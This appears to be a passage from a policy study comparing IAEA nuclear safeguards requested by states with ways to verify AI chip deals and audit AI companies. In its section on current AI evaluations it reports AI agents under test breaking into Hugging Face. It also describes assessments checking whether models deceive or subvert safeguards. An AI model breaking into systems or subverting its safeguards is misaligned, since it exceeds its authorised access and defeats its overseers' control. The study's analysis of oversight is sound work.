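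Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, called the inspection terms "very satisfactory" for this specific agreement, but acknowledged that the Additional Protocol gives more access and said Saudi Arabia might adopt it one day. The Times of Israel, carrying a Reuters report, notes that he is a candidate for UN secretary-general and needs the United States at least not to oppose him. His candidacy is a reason to discount his enthusiasm, but it doesn't change what the agreement allows. Senator John Cornyn, a Texas Republican, defended the deal more confidently in WPXI's *Trump's Saudi civilian nuclear deal faces a key Senate vote*, saying the IAEA's monitoring would reveal "if there were anything different going on".

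Grossi's case is reasonable for fuel, which inspectors can count at a known site. It is much weaker for enrichment, which the deal could allow in Saudi Arabia after a two-year joint study and a further written agreement. The Arms Control Association warns that Saudi staff might learn how the technology works even if Americans ran the plant. They could then use that knowledge in a building that is not on the list, and inspectors' counts at the covered sites would not reveal it. The limit on access therefore leaves inspectors unable to check part of what the deal itself promises, as well as the rest of the Saudi programme. An analysis at Just Security, a law and policy journal, had suggested a special arrangement that would let the Agency investigate undeclared activities while keeping inspectors out of sensitive government and cultural sites. The signed text addresses the Saudi concern about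 sensitive sites but apparently does not let the Agency investigate undeclared activities.

Grossi said that the agreement was "fully aligned with the legal framework that we have at the IAEA", but the reports of his remarks do not cite an article of the Statute. A joint request about a bilateral deal looks like a plain case of Article III.A.5. However, Grossi also said that Saudi Arabia had accepted additional measures "on a voluntary basis", which might instead rest on the provision for a state's own activities. In that case, the Saudi request could stand by itself if Washington later withdrew.

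Congress had not acted on the deal by early December 2026. The deal takes effect after a review period unless both chambers pass a resolution of disapproval, which President Trump could veto. House Democrats announced such a resolution in September, according to JNS's *House Dems introduce resolution to disapprove Saudi nuclear deal*. The Straits Times' *US senators expect vote soon on bid to block Saudi nuclear pact* reported on 1 December that a Senate vote was days away. Jeff Merkley, one of the sponsors, told Jewish Insider that the House could not vote in time (*Merkley, Markey move to force vote on Saudi nuclear deal*, 2026). The review period ends on 13 December according to Jewish Insider, or on 14 December according to ETV Bharat's *Trump's Saudi Civilian Nuclear Deal Faces A Key Senate Vote* (2026).

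Even then, the two governments have to exchange letters, and Trump has suggested he may not do so until Saudi Arabia normalises relations with Israel. No nuclear material or equipment can move under the deal before the safeguards agreement is in force, according to an administration report described in the Arms Control Association's *U.S.-Saudi Deal Said to Loosen Nonproliferation Vows*.

### A checklist for a chip deal

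Suppose that state A sells state B the 20,000 chips at site Y, on condition that they stay there and that nobody uses them for a training run above 10²⁶ FLOP. Both states ask a body to check that these conditions are met. Saudi Arabia's special terms depend on a comprehensive agreement, but B has no such agreement for AI, so nobody will check anything the new agreement leaves out. The two states and the body must settle eight clauses.

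1. **Scope: the listed chips, or the whole site?** A list of serial numbers is easy to agree on and keeps inspectors away from B's other business. But site Y may also hold chips from elsewhere, and one training run can use both. INFCIRC/66 deals with a similar problem in fuel plants. Inspectors keep to the safeguarded material where the operator can process it separately, and otherwise the whole batch comes under safeguards. By the same rule, a job that mixed listed and unlisted chips would be open to inspection in full. Nuclear safeguards also extend to plutonium produced from safeguarded fuel, which raises the question of whether the text should cover models trained on the chips. A may care more about the models than the hardware. But B can copy a model without leaving anything for an inspector to count, so the parties would do better to cover the training run and leave the finished model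 out.

2. **Declarations: an inventory, or plans as well?** B could declare only its chips, halls and computing jobs, or add its customers, orders and building plans, much as Saudi Arabia must file a ten-year plan. Plans help inspectors notice a power line that is too large for the declared halls. They are also what B's competitors would most like to see. In either case A should declare its shipments too, so that the body can match the two lists. The Saudi allowance of 180 days for the first declaration would be far too long here. Site Y could complete a forbidden run in about 145 days at a realistic speed, so B should declare before the chips are switched on.

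3. **Access: named halls, or other places when there is a reason?** B will want to keep inspectors out of government buildings, and a short list of halls makes that simple. But chips fit in a lorry. If a shipping record places ten missing racks at another address, inspectors who can only revisit site Y will learn nothing more. The text could let them into the second address within a fixed number of days, with a right for B to cover unrelated equipment. It should also state what happens if B refuses. A duty to consult, as in the Saudi text, has no obvious end, whereas a deadline of 30 days would let the body report that it could not confirm the count.

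4. **Notice: hours, or weeks?** Long notice is cheaper and disturbs the operator less. For counting chips it is also fairly safe, because at 72 chips to a rack the 20,000 chips fill 278 racks, and moving them out and back would be hard to hide. Computing jobs are different, since an operator can stop one in minutes. Short notice helps only if the site keeps logs that its staff cannot quietly alter. The number of visits matters as well. A forbidden run at full speed takes about 58 days, so six evenly spaced visits a year, 61 days apart, could miss it, and seven could not.

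5. **Secrecy: may inspectors take records away?** INFCIRC/66 forbids Agency staff to disclose commercial secrets, but B's customers may doubt that an inspector from a rival country will forget what he has read. They would prefer him to read the records on site and leave with nothing. The body would then have no means of getting a second opinion or comparing this year's records with last year's. One compromise is to keep the records at site Y and let inspectors take the totals and a digital fingerprint of each file, a short code that changes if anyone edits the file.

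6. **Duration: a fixed term, or the life of the chips?** US law requires safeguards on exported nuclear material and equipment to last in perpetuity, even though the Saudi agreement itself runs for 30 years. A fixed term gives B certainty and forces both sides to update rules that will age quickly. But if the term ends first, B keeps the chips and loses the obligation. Since chips become obsolete within years, covering them for life costs B little. INFCIRC/66 ends safeguards on material that goes back to its supplier or is no longer usable, and a chip deal could likewise release chips that B returns or destroys in front of an inspector.

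7. **Findings: who receives them?** Under INFCIRC/66 the Agency may give its Board specific information where the Board needs it, and publish summary lists of safeguarded items, but it can publish more only if all the states directly concerned agree. A supplier that has given up its own inspections therefore has no automatic right to the details. This encourages B to open its doors, because A's intelligence services will not read the inspectors' notes. But A has to decide on the next export licence, and a bare "no breach found" gives it little to go on. A reasonable middle course is to send both states the result for each separate promise. They should also publish the terms. The American administration classified two side letters to the Saudi deal, and JNS reports that 18 senators, two of them Republicans, asked for their release. Third countries can't judge a finding if they can't read what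 the inspectors were supposed to check.

8. **Withdrawal: do the checks stop if one party takes back its request?** If both had to ask, it may seem fair that either can call the checks off. Against this, the chips will still be in B, and a party under suspicion could end an inquiry whenever it liked. The two states' positions also differ. When the United States left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018, IAEA inspectors went on checking, and Iran kept applying the Additional Protocol until 2021. B might similarly want to go on proving its good faith after A had lost interest, and the text should allow it to. If B withdraws, a year's notice would outlast a run of 145 days, and A's suspended right to inspect for itself should revive on the day the body leaves.

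If A has inspectors check the chips instead of doing it itself, other countries may believe the result. But the checks are slower, and A loses some control over what the inspectors look for. A supplier that values control above all would be right to keep doing the checks itself.

### Agreements with more than two members

INFCIRC/66 requires all parties to an arrangement to request safeguards, and requires a safeguards agreement with the state where the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is to apply them. A pact of ten states could therefore need ten requests and ten negotiations. Alternatively, an organisation could act on behalf of the group. The safeguards agreement among the European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom), its member states and the IAEA, in the copy at Law Insider, makes Euratom a party alongside the states, and its preamble cites the clause on requests for safeguards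 in Article III.A.5 of the IAEA Statute.

An organisation can request safeguards on behalf of its members only if they have agreed how it makes decisions. Requiring unanimity gives every member a veto, which at least protects it from inspections it does not want. Members could instead agree at the founding of the pact that a majority may make requests for all of them. A state could then face inspections it had voted against, having consented to them only in general terms years earlier. A government that feels ambushed can obstruct inspectors, so majority requests are better suited to counting hardware than to anything that involves a member's security services.

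The agreement needs a separate procedure for changing its rules. Agreements concluded under the Agency's earlier safeguards rules stayed under them unless every state party asked for the new ones, so a single state could keep the others on outdated rules. That was tolerable for reactors, whose design changes slowly. For chips, which change faster, the members could let a majority update the technical annexes, such as the list of chips or the weighting for performance, and require unanimity only for new obligations.

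A group of states may also have its own inspectors. Argentina and Brazil, which had both developed uranium enrichment outside comprehensive safeguards, created the Brazilian–Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC) in 1991. Inspectors from each country check the other's facilities. Later that year, the two states, ABACC and the IAEA signed an agreement that covers all nuclear material in both countries. The IAEA uses ABACC's work and coordinates inspections with it to avoid duplication, but reaches its own conclusions.

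Neighbours have strong reasons to inspect each other carefully, and their inspectors know the plants, the languages and the people. Mutual inspection also makes outside inspection easier to accept, since each country inspects as well as being inspected. The arrangement has some recognition abroad. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting states, recommends the Additional Protocol as a condition for selling enrichment technology but, as the Arms Control Association notes, accepts a regional system approved by the IAEA Board in the meantime.

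The danger is that the two neighbours may come to share an interest in hiding something from other countries. Brazil tested the system's outside check in 2004, when it screened its centrifuges at Resende from IAEA inspectors to protect what it called commercial secrets. Brazil and the IAEA settled on a method that let inspectors verify the material without fully seeing the machines. If ABACC had been the only inspectorate, other countries would have had to trust a body that belonged to Brazil and its closest partner.

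Two Gulf states that buy American chips could copy this design. Engineers from each state would count the racks in the other's data centres, and a global body would repeat a sample of the counts. The global body would have to choose the sample itself, after the regional inspectors had submitted their figures.

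## Safeguarding one state's own activities at its request

A state can also ask for safeguards when it has no partner and has bought nothing. It gets no shipment in return for tolerating inspectors, so it needs another reason to invite them.

In 1993 President F. W. de Klerk revealed that South Africa had built six nuclear weapons and taken them apart before joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty. By then the country was under comprehensive safeguards, but other governments had little reason to take his word about a secret programme that no longer existed. To reassure them, South Africa invited the IAEA to visit the former weapons sites and read their records, which went beyond what its safeguards agreement required. *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1995), a study by the Office of Technology Assessment for the US Congress, counts this check among the high-stakes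 tasks that drew attention to the Agency in those years.

Other states request safeguards because they want supplies. Exporters hesitate to sell reactors or fuel to a country that nobody inspects, which is why the U.S. Department of Energy's *Introduction to International Safeguards* credits safeguards with making nuclear trade possible. A state may also want to answer the complaint that it escapes checks it recommends to everyone else. A government that is new to a technology may want its regulators to learn from experienced inspectors. Under the INFCIRC/66 rules in the *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), inspections are meant to help states comply as well as to check whether they do.

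Under the same rules, a state can't submit a plant that is impossible to inspect. Before accepting a facility that a state has volunteered, the Agency reviews the design to confirm that safeguards will work there.

### The voluntary offers of the nuclear-weapon states

The Non-Proliferation Treaty doesn't require the five nuclear-weapon states it recognises (the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China) to accept safeguards. During the treaty negotiations, West Germany, Japan and other industrial countries objected that inspectors would burden their nuclear companies and might see trade secrets, while American and British competitors would not be inspected. President Lyndon Johnson responded in December 1967 by offering American nuclear plants for inspection, except those with direct national security significance. Britain made a similar offer within days. The other three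 states followed later, and the last of the five agreements took effect in 1989.

A voluntary offer works in four steps:

1. The state gives the Agency a list of eligible facilities. The American and British offers cover civilian plants in general, with exceptions for national security, whereas France, Russia and China offer only what they choose to name.
2. The Agency selects the facilities it wants to inspect. It need not select any.
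3. The operator of a selected facility supplies design information and accounts, and inspectors visit, much as they would in any other country. An eligible facility that the Agency has not selected gets no routine inspections.
4. The state may later take a facility off the list, or withdraw material from safeguards, as long as it follows the procedure in its agreement.

The Agency selects very few facilities in the five states for safeguards. In 2024, ten facilities there were under safeguards or held safeguarded material, according to the Hiroshima Organization for Global Peace's *Hiroshima Report 2026* (2026). France and the United Kingdom had three each, China had two, and Russia and the United States had one each. Four of the ten were storage facilities and three were enrichment plants. Only one, in China, was a power reactor, although the five states together run roughly 250. The IAEA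 reports that its inspectors worked at more than 1,300 facilities and other locations worldwide that year.

The Agency does not publish how often it inspects in these states, but two of them publish figures. France had 17 facilities open to inspection in 2024, of which the Agency selected three: the reprocessing plant at La Hague, the Georges Besse enrichment plant and a fuel plant at Marcoule. Inspectors made ten visits, totalling 61 person-days. The British regulator counted 37 IAEA inspections. The American list has included well over 200 facilities, and the Agency was inspecting one of them.

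These counts change slowly. The 2019 list on the website Hiroshima for Peace also includes a Chinese research reactor that is missing from its 2022 list. The lists don't show whether China removed it or the Agency stopped selecting it. The Agency's Board has since received the implementation report for 2025, and Australia commented on it in June 2026 (Australian Embassy and Permanent Mission to the United Nations, Vienna, *Agenda item 5(c)*, 2026).

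The Agency selects few plants partly because its budget is limited. Inspecting a French plant takes inspectors' time away from countries where a diversion could create a new nuclear power, and the Office of Technology Assessment complained in 1995 that member states had allowed the Agency no real growth in its budget for a decade. Inspections at these plants do let the Agency try out new methods and equipment, as the U.S. Department of Energy explains. The Agency can also save work by checking material before a nuclear-weapon state exports it to countries under comprehensive safeguards. Enrichment plants are an efficient choice for this because they sell fuel to many countries.

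### What those inspections can show

The IAEA concluded for 2024 that nuclear material under safeguards "in selected facilities" in the five states had either stayed in peaceful use or left safeguards by a route that the agreements allow. Inspectors checked that nobody removed material without following the procedure, but a reader cannot tell from the conclusion whether a state withdrew nothing, a few grams or several tonnes.

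For 75 states with comprehensive safeguards and an additional protocol, the Agency could go much further and conclude that "all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities". It could never conclude this for the five nuclear-weapon states, since they openly keep material for weapons. The Agency also doesn't have access to all their nuclear facilities, according to NEI Magazine's summary of the 2023 results.

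Safeguards also have limits inside a selected plant. The Office of Technology Assessment doubted in 1995 that the accounting methods of the time could reliably detect the loss of one bomb's worth of plutonium a year from a plant that reprocessed much more than 100 tonnes of used fuel annually. La Hague is many times that size. Cameras, seals and design checks add confidence, but the office found it hard to determine how much. The question is less pressing in France because its government already has nuclear weapons and would gain little from diverting its own plutonium.

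The offers partly met the commercial complaint about unequal treatment, because British and French enrichment plants now receive inspectors as their competitors abroad do. The offers did not settle the wider complaint about unequal treatment. In 2025 the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, again called on the nuclear-weapon states to accept comprehensive safeguards, according to the Hiroshima Organization for Global Peace.

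### India's list, which is hard to shorten

India requested safeguards to gain access to foreign reactors and uranium. It had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and would not give up its nuclear weapons, so most suppliers refused to sell it either. In 2005 it agreed with the United States to separate its civilian nuclear facilities from its military ones and put the civilian ones under safeguards. Under a 2006 plan, safeguards would cover 14 of the 22 power reactors India was then running or building, in stages up to 2014. India kept the other eight outside safeguards, along with its breeder reactors, which produce plutonium as they run.

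The IAEA's Board approved India's safeguards agreement in August 2008. The Nuclear Suppliers Group lifted its ban on trade with India a month later, and the agreement took effect in 2009. India alone decides which facilities to offer, but safeguards on a listed facility end only when India and the IAEA jointly find that it is no longer usable for relevant nuclear work. The nuclear-weapon states have no such restriction on their offers.

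The preamble notes that India may take "corrective measures" to keep its civilian reactors running if foreign fuel supplies are interrupted, but it does not define those measures. Critics feared that India might use this possible loophole to withdraw reactors from safeguards.

According to the 2024 figures, 11 power reactors, three fuel fabrication plants and two stores in India were under safeguards or held safeguarded material. The Hiroshima Organization for Global Peace reports that India has designated all its civilian facilities for safeguards, which is true almost by definition because India decided which facilities were civilian.

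### Does it matter what the state leaves out?

A state that requests safeguards on its own activities can list only those it doesn't mind showing. Israel has one facility under safeguards, a research reactor, but not the reactor at Dimona, which most outside experts believe made the plutonium for its undeclared weapons. For 2024 the IAEA concluded that the safeguarded items in India, Israel and Pakistan had remained in peaceful activities. This conclusion is correct even though experts believe that all three have nuclear arsenals, because it covers only the safeguarded items.

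Safeguards can even make it easier to supply a country's military programme. Suppose a country mines 400 tonnes of uranium a year and its civilian reactors use 350, which leaves 50 for weapons. If it puts those reactors under safeguards and gains the right to import 350 tonnes a year for them, it can use all 400 tonnes of its own uranium for weapons, eight times as much as before, without diverting any of the imports. Critics of the Indian deal made this argument because India was short of uranium at the time.

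Supporters reply that safeguards restrict how the facilities they cover can be used. Before 2009, India could have used several of its uninspected power reactors to make plutonium for weapons. Once a reactor is listed for safeguards, neither its fuel nor the plutonium it produces may go to the military, and an attempt to move either would risk detection. The Office of Technology Assessment similarly says that safeguards in general can't stop a state from developing nuclear weapons, but make it much harder to use the inspected facilities for that purpose. Even a wider legal obligation doesn't guarantee that inspectors see everything, since part of Iraq's secret programme was close to sites that the Agency was inspecting.

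The reply works well for India's list but poorly for the voluntary offers, because safeguards are of little use if the state can withdraw a facility after giving notice. It also doesn't address the uranium example, in which nothing moves between safeguarded and unsafeguarded facilities. Before giving a state credit for an offer, other governments should ask whether it could have misused the listed facility, whether it can withdraw the facility, and what the deal frees for use elsewhere.

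### What a state might offer in AI

The reasons for inviting inspectors apply fairly easily to AI. A state that wants advanced chips could offer its data centres for inspection, as India offered its reactors. The complaint of 1967 could also return if the United States wanted an outside body to inspect data centres in the Gulf, since their owners might reasonably ask why American data centres were exempt.

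A public supercomputer is the easiest thing for a state to offer for safeguards, because the government controls it and many of its users are university researchers with few trade secrets. But the offer may be worth little. Britain's Isambard-AI, in Bristol, has about 5,400 Nvidia chips. If each performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would occupy the whole machine at full speed for more than 210 days, leaving no capacity for other users. Britain would therefore give up nothing by promising to stay below that limit. A limit of 10²⁵ FLOP, which the machine could reach in about three weeks, would be a real restriction. Inspectors might still accept the easier offer to practise reading the logs, provided it is presented only as practice.

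A national training project, such as a government-funded model in the country's own language, needs a different kind of list, one that names the project and every site that works on it, because the developer may move the work between data centres. India's separation plan put one reprocessing plant under safeguards only during the periods when the plant handled safeguarded fuel. A data centre could likewise come under safeguards for the three months in which it trained the national model. It would have to keep its records for longer than that. INFCIRC/66 requires operators to keep theirs for at least two years.

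When a government deploys a model, the promise concerns how officials use it. A tax office might promise to use only the version that a national institute had tested. On a day the office did not choose, an inspector could check that the model in use has the same digital fingerprint as the tested one. The finding would cover only the tax office, even if the police bought the same software.

### Choosing, excluding and removing sites

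The state would list the sites open to inspection, and the safeguards body would choose which of them to inspect. If the government did both, the body would see only the sites the government had picked to make a good impression. Every listed site should start keeping the agreed records on the day it joins the list, whether or not the body has selected it. Otherwise an inspector who arrives in July could not check what happened in March, and the operators of unselected sites would have no reason to act as if they might be inspected.

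Most governments will exclude military and intelligence work. This is harder to do in a data centre than in a nuclear plant, because the same chips can serve a hospital in the morning and an intelligence service at night. If the state may exclude individual jobs, an operator can label a training run it wants to hide as secret, and the inspector cannot examine it. Excluding whole halls with their own power supply is safer, because inspectors can then estimate from electricity use how much computing happens in them, and the body can publish the excluded share. A government that finds even this too revealing should leave the whole site off the list.

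Adding a site is simple. The state declares it, the body reviews the layout, and inspectors make a first count. Removal needs stricter rules than the nuclear-weapon states accepted. Material they withdraw joins a military stock that everyone knows about, whereas a state might remove a data centre precisely in order to start a run that it had promised not to do. The terms could require:

- a period of notice, and a last inspection that covers the logs up to the final day;
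- no removal of a selected site until the inspection is over;
- a public notice that the site has left the list.

The state could also replace the safeguarded site with another. Under INFCIRC/66, a state may remove nuclear material from safeguards by substituting material of the same element with at least as much fissionable content, at a similar or higher concentration. For AI, a state could release one data centre by listing another with at least as many chips, each at least as powerful, so that the total amount of safeguarded computing doesn't fall. Substitution wouldn't address a half-trained model already held at the released site, so the last inspection should come before the swap.

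### Ten data centres, two inspected

Suppose a state lists ten data centres and says that nobody used any of them for a training run above 10²⁶ FLOP between January and June. All ten operators file their declarations. In July the body selects sites 3 and 8. Inspectors count the chips there, read the job logs for those six months and compare them with the electricity records, and everything matches.

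For these two sites, the body can report exactly that. Whether it can say anything about the other eight depends on how it chose the two. If the government suggested sites 3 and 8, or knew about the choice before filing its declarations, the result is no evidence about the rest. If the body drew lots after the government filed them, the result is weak evidence. If inspectors always recognise a breach at a site they visit, two random visits would still miss a single site in breach 80 per cent of the time. With five sites in breach, both visits would find nothing only about 22 per cent of the time. The result therefore makes widespread cheating less likely, but a single forbidden run, which may be the only one that matters, could easily go undetected.

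| Statement | Does the result support it? |
|---|---|
| The chips at sites 3 and 8 matched the declarations on the days of the visits | Yes |
| Inspectors found no sign of a run above the limit at sites 3 and 8 from January to June | Yes |
| No such run took place at sites 3 and 8 in those months | Yes, if the logs and electricity records are sound |
| Most of the ten sites kept the promise | Weakly, and only if the body chose at random |
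| All ten sites kept the promise | No |
| Nobody in the country trained a model above the limit | No |
| The country's AI is safe or peaceful | No, because nobody checked this |

More visits would provide better evidence about the ten listed sites, but not about the rest of the country. Even if inspectors visited all ten, the government would still have written the list, and the forbidden run could have taken place at an eleventh data centre. The body can at least tell readers roughly what share of the country's chips the list covers. If the ten sites hold 100,000 chips, and sales and electricity figures suggest that the country has about 400,000, the share is roughly a quarter. The body should label this figure as an estimate.

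The finding should also report what stayed under safeguards separately from what left, whereas the IAEA tends to combine the two when it reports on nuclear material. If the state removed site 5 in March, the finding should give the date and say whether inspectors saw the site's logs before the removal. If the state removed nothing, the finding could read: "The state listed ten data centres and removed none. We chose two at random and found no run above the limit there between January and June. We did not inspect the other eight, and we do not know how many more data centres the country has."

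## Safeguarding a company's activities at its request

The IAEA's clause lets only states request safeguards. Kirchschlaeger's *An International Data-Based Systems Agency IDA* proposes, in a single line, that companies could request them too. But a company controls much less than a state does, and it cannot itself grant some of what inspectors need.

### What a company cannot consent to

A company can let inspectors into its halls, hand over its job logs and tell its engineers to answer questions, but it can't issue visas or guarantee that the police won't seize an inspector's notes. Inspectors from international organisations normally have immunity, which states grant by treaty. Local courts can't try them for what they say, write or do in their official work, and officials can't seize their papers. Without immunity, an inspector who copies a job log at site Y could be sued by one of the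 company's customers for taking its trade secrets. A promise by the company not to sue wouldn't bind the customer, and only the host state can keep the case out of court.

Export controls raise a similar problem. Under American rules, showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. An American developer might therefore need a licence before letting a Chinese inspector read controlled source code. Only the government could exempt the inspecting body's staff. A developer also cannot show inspectors the secrets it holds for defence or intelligence customers.

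A willing company can do little when its government objects, as a long dispute over company accounts shows. American law requires the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, the US audit regulator, to inspect the auditors of every company listed in the United States. For more than a decade China kept the board from inspecting auditors on its territory, citing sovereignty and state secrets. The Chinese companies wanted to keep their listings but could not overrule Beijing. In 2020 Congress threatened to ban trading in their shares, and in August 2022 the two countries' authorities signed an agreement on access. American inspectors read the audit papers in Hong Kong that autumn.

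The company's own agreement with the body would be a contract rather than a treaty. In 1952 the International Court of Justice rejected Britain's argument that an oil concession between Iran and the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company was also a treaty between the two states. The court held that the concession was a contract between a government and a foreign company, and that Britain was not a party to it. A contract needs a governing law and a way to settle disputes. Since international organisations are generally immune from suit in national courts, the parties would have to agree on arbitration. Arbitration would help the body because courts in most countries will enforce an arbitral award against a company's assets, whereas if a state turns inspectors away, the body can often do little more than report it.

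Safeguards on a company therefore need two agreements. A contract with the company covers access, fees and publication, and a treaty with the host state covers visas, immunity, export licences and secrets. The state has to sign only once, because the treaty can also cover every company on its territory that applies later.

Kirchschlaeger's agency might also bind companies through membership. Its penalties include suspending a company's membership rights, which implies that companies could join. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, already admits hundreds of companies as "sector members" with their governments' approval. But they join to help write technical standards, and joining doesn't give the union the right to inspect them.

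### Three designs

In the first design, the company applies to the body and the host state consents. The company can apply as soon as it has a reason to, and its government doesn't need to care about AI safeguards as long as it doesn't object. The contract also binds the organisation that runs the data centre. But a government that consents case by case has a veto, and may use it to protect a favoured company from embarrassment. A training run split between Norway and Texas would need consent from two governments. States could reduce the problem by giving standing consent in the treaty, with 30 days to object to a particular application. The body would publish any objection, so that nobody mistook a government's refusal for the company's.

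In the second design, the state makes the request on the company's behalf. The 1956 clause already allows this, and private nuclear plants come under safeguards this way. In the United States, the government rather than the plant's operator has the agreement with the IAEA, and the nuclear regulator requires the operator to keep the records and admit the inspectors. The company can't cancel the checks when they become awkward, and a single agreement can settle the rules on immunity and secrecy.

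However, most governments have no power over AI developers comparable to reactor licensing, so they would have to pass a law or rely on persuasion. A government might request safeguards for its national champion and ignore a smaller rival that wanted the same credential. It can offer only sites on its own territory for safeguards. Once the state has made the promise, a breach by the company becomes a breach by the state, which gives the government a reason to help hide it.

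In the third design, the body writes the standard and accredits private auditors, and companies hire them. This needs neither a treaty nor a large inspectorate, and it could start within months. Local auditors don't need visas, and they raise fewer problems under export law. The weakness is that the company chooses and pays its auditor, while the body sees little more than the auditor's paperwork.

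The UN has tried this with carbon credits. Under the Kyoto Protocol's Clean Development Mechanism, a UN board accredited private firms to check projects that claimed to cut emissions, and the project developers paid those firms. Between 2008 and 2010 the board temporarily suspended several of them, including the large certifiers DNV, SGS and TÜV SÜD, over faults in how they reviewed projects. So an accrediting body can discipline auditors if it checks their work itself. But accreditation had not prevented these faults, even at the best-known firms in the market.

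The first design, with standing consent, suits most companies best, because the company answers for its own promise and the government can't easily block the request by not responding. The second is better when the company's promise is really the state's, as with chips that a government imported under conditions. Under either design, accredited auditors could do routine work such as counting racks, provided the body repeats a sample of the counts.

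### How AI companies invite outsiders in now

AI companies have no international body to apply to, so they choose private evaluators and agree terms with each. The best-documented case began in July 2026, when AI agents that the American developer OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI allowed an investigation by two staff members of METR, a Californian non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risk of losing control of AI. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms and the findings.

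OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had asked for. They left out whether the incident was part of a wider pattern and how well OpenAI's safeguards and its own investigation had worked. OpenAI planned for two days on its premises, then invited the team back twice, for a total of six days. The investigators spoke with nine researchers in some depth. They could not run the main model involved, which OpenAI had locked away after the incident, and had to request datasets rather than take data directly from the company's systems. On the first two visits they worked from about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected. They received a much fuller set of 1,196 only on the third visit.

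The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators of such incidents to be able to run every model involved and search the training data, so by METR's standard the access was partial. But OpenAI provided more data when the team pointed out gaps, and Wijk and colleagues say this greatly strengthened their report.

The team had the right to publish the broad scope and terms of its work. OpenAI could redact any other non-public information, but the report says at the start that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the text notes it. The investigators also admit that they worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and that this affected their judgement in drafting, editing and redacting. They stand by their conclusions, and there is no sign that they hid a finding. Still, inspectors who depend on companies for future invitations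 have a reason to soften their criticism, though few admit it so openly.

In September 2026 two companies promised outside evaluators more lasting access. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged on the 12th to let them work inside his company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon promised "employee-like access". Six days later, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) named the company's first embedded evaluator, Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. Embedded evaluators are to have access comparable to an employee's, follow models through training, speak to staff and verify that the company keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic added that no standards yet exist for what they may see or how they should report it.

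OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names the four organisations it chose: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months, according to the terms that the blogger thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. They will test four claims, including that OpenAI's models have not tried to subvert its safeguards during internal use. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the tests that OpenAI runs on its own models for faults such as deception. METR will look at alignment (whether a model does what its developers intend) and at monitoring during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Goodfire will analyse models during training, but its "primary audience" is OpenAI's own researchers, according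 to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. That makes Goodfire's work closer to consultancy than to inspection, although it will also publish findings.

Critics said this fell short of Altman's promise. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out that OpenAI can in many cases approve the members of the teams and choose which staff they speak to. (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.) OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be less extensive than METR had proposed. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, complained that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that there is no standard yet for such assessments,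 that it expects to deepen them, and that assessors may ask to speak to staff it has not already approved.

The critics worry too much about the narrow scope. Apollo's four claims are far closer to being testable than a general verdict that OpenAI is safe. OpenAI's control over conversations is more serious. If staff who are not on OpenAI's list approach Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An inspector most needs to meet employees who know about an undeclared test, and they are unlikely to be on a list that the company drew up.

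Publication has been harder to agree on than access. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports, citing two people familiar with the talks, that in early October Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control, although each had publicly promised evaluators independence. Both companies disputed this. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before control their conclusions and what they publish, but that it reserves the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said that it redacts confidential information but does not ask to approve the full text. A contract that Reuters saw bars an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent, but readers may need information that a company regards as confidential in order to judge a risk.

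Companies can also give national institutes access to their models. Anthropic and OpenAI agreed in August 2024 to give the American institute access to major new models before and after release, and the British institute also tests models before release. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that a June 2026 order asks for a month of such access to advanced models, down from 90 days in an earlier draft. Unlike a non-profit, a government can clear its own testers to see secrets. But each institute works for one government, so the American institute's findings may not persuade the Chinese government. The American testing centre is also short of money, with only $15 million a year, according to Lee and Hedlin's *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*.

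In the White House accord of late September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia promised to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). President Trump has called the one-page text "morally binding", but Reuters notes that it contains nothing on how the outside reviews should work. Lee and Hedlin add that it doesn't require companies to report safety problems to regulators. OpenAI presents its four assessments as support for its commitments under the accord. That may well be right, but the text sets no standard, so each company can decide for itself what keeping the promise means.

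### A working precedent in medicines

Drug manufacturers have been able to apply to an international body for an examination since 2001. The World Health Organization (WHO) checks medicines for its prequalification list, which tells UN agencies and other buyers which products meet its standards. The programme began with medicines for HIV, tuberculosis and malaria, at a time when donors wanted to buy cheap generic drugs for countries whose own regulators could not easily test them. The manufacturer applies directly, and its government does not have to sponsor it. An application goes through six steps:

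1. WHO publishes an invitation that lists the medicines it is willing to assess.
2. The manufacturer sends samples and a file on the product's ingredients, production and stability. For most generic tablets, the file also includes a study showing that patients absorb the drug as they absorb the original.
3. Assessors, many of them from national regulators, review the file and send back questions.
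4. Inspectors visit the factory and, where necessary, the plant that makes the active ingredient and the laboratory that ran the study.
5. If the product passes, WHO adds it to the list and publishes summaries of the assessment and the inspection.
6. The manufacturer reports later changes and accepts repeat inspections. WHO may test samples from the market, and can suspend a product or remove it from the list.

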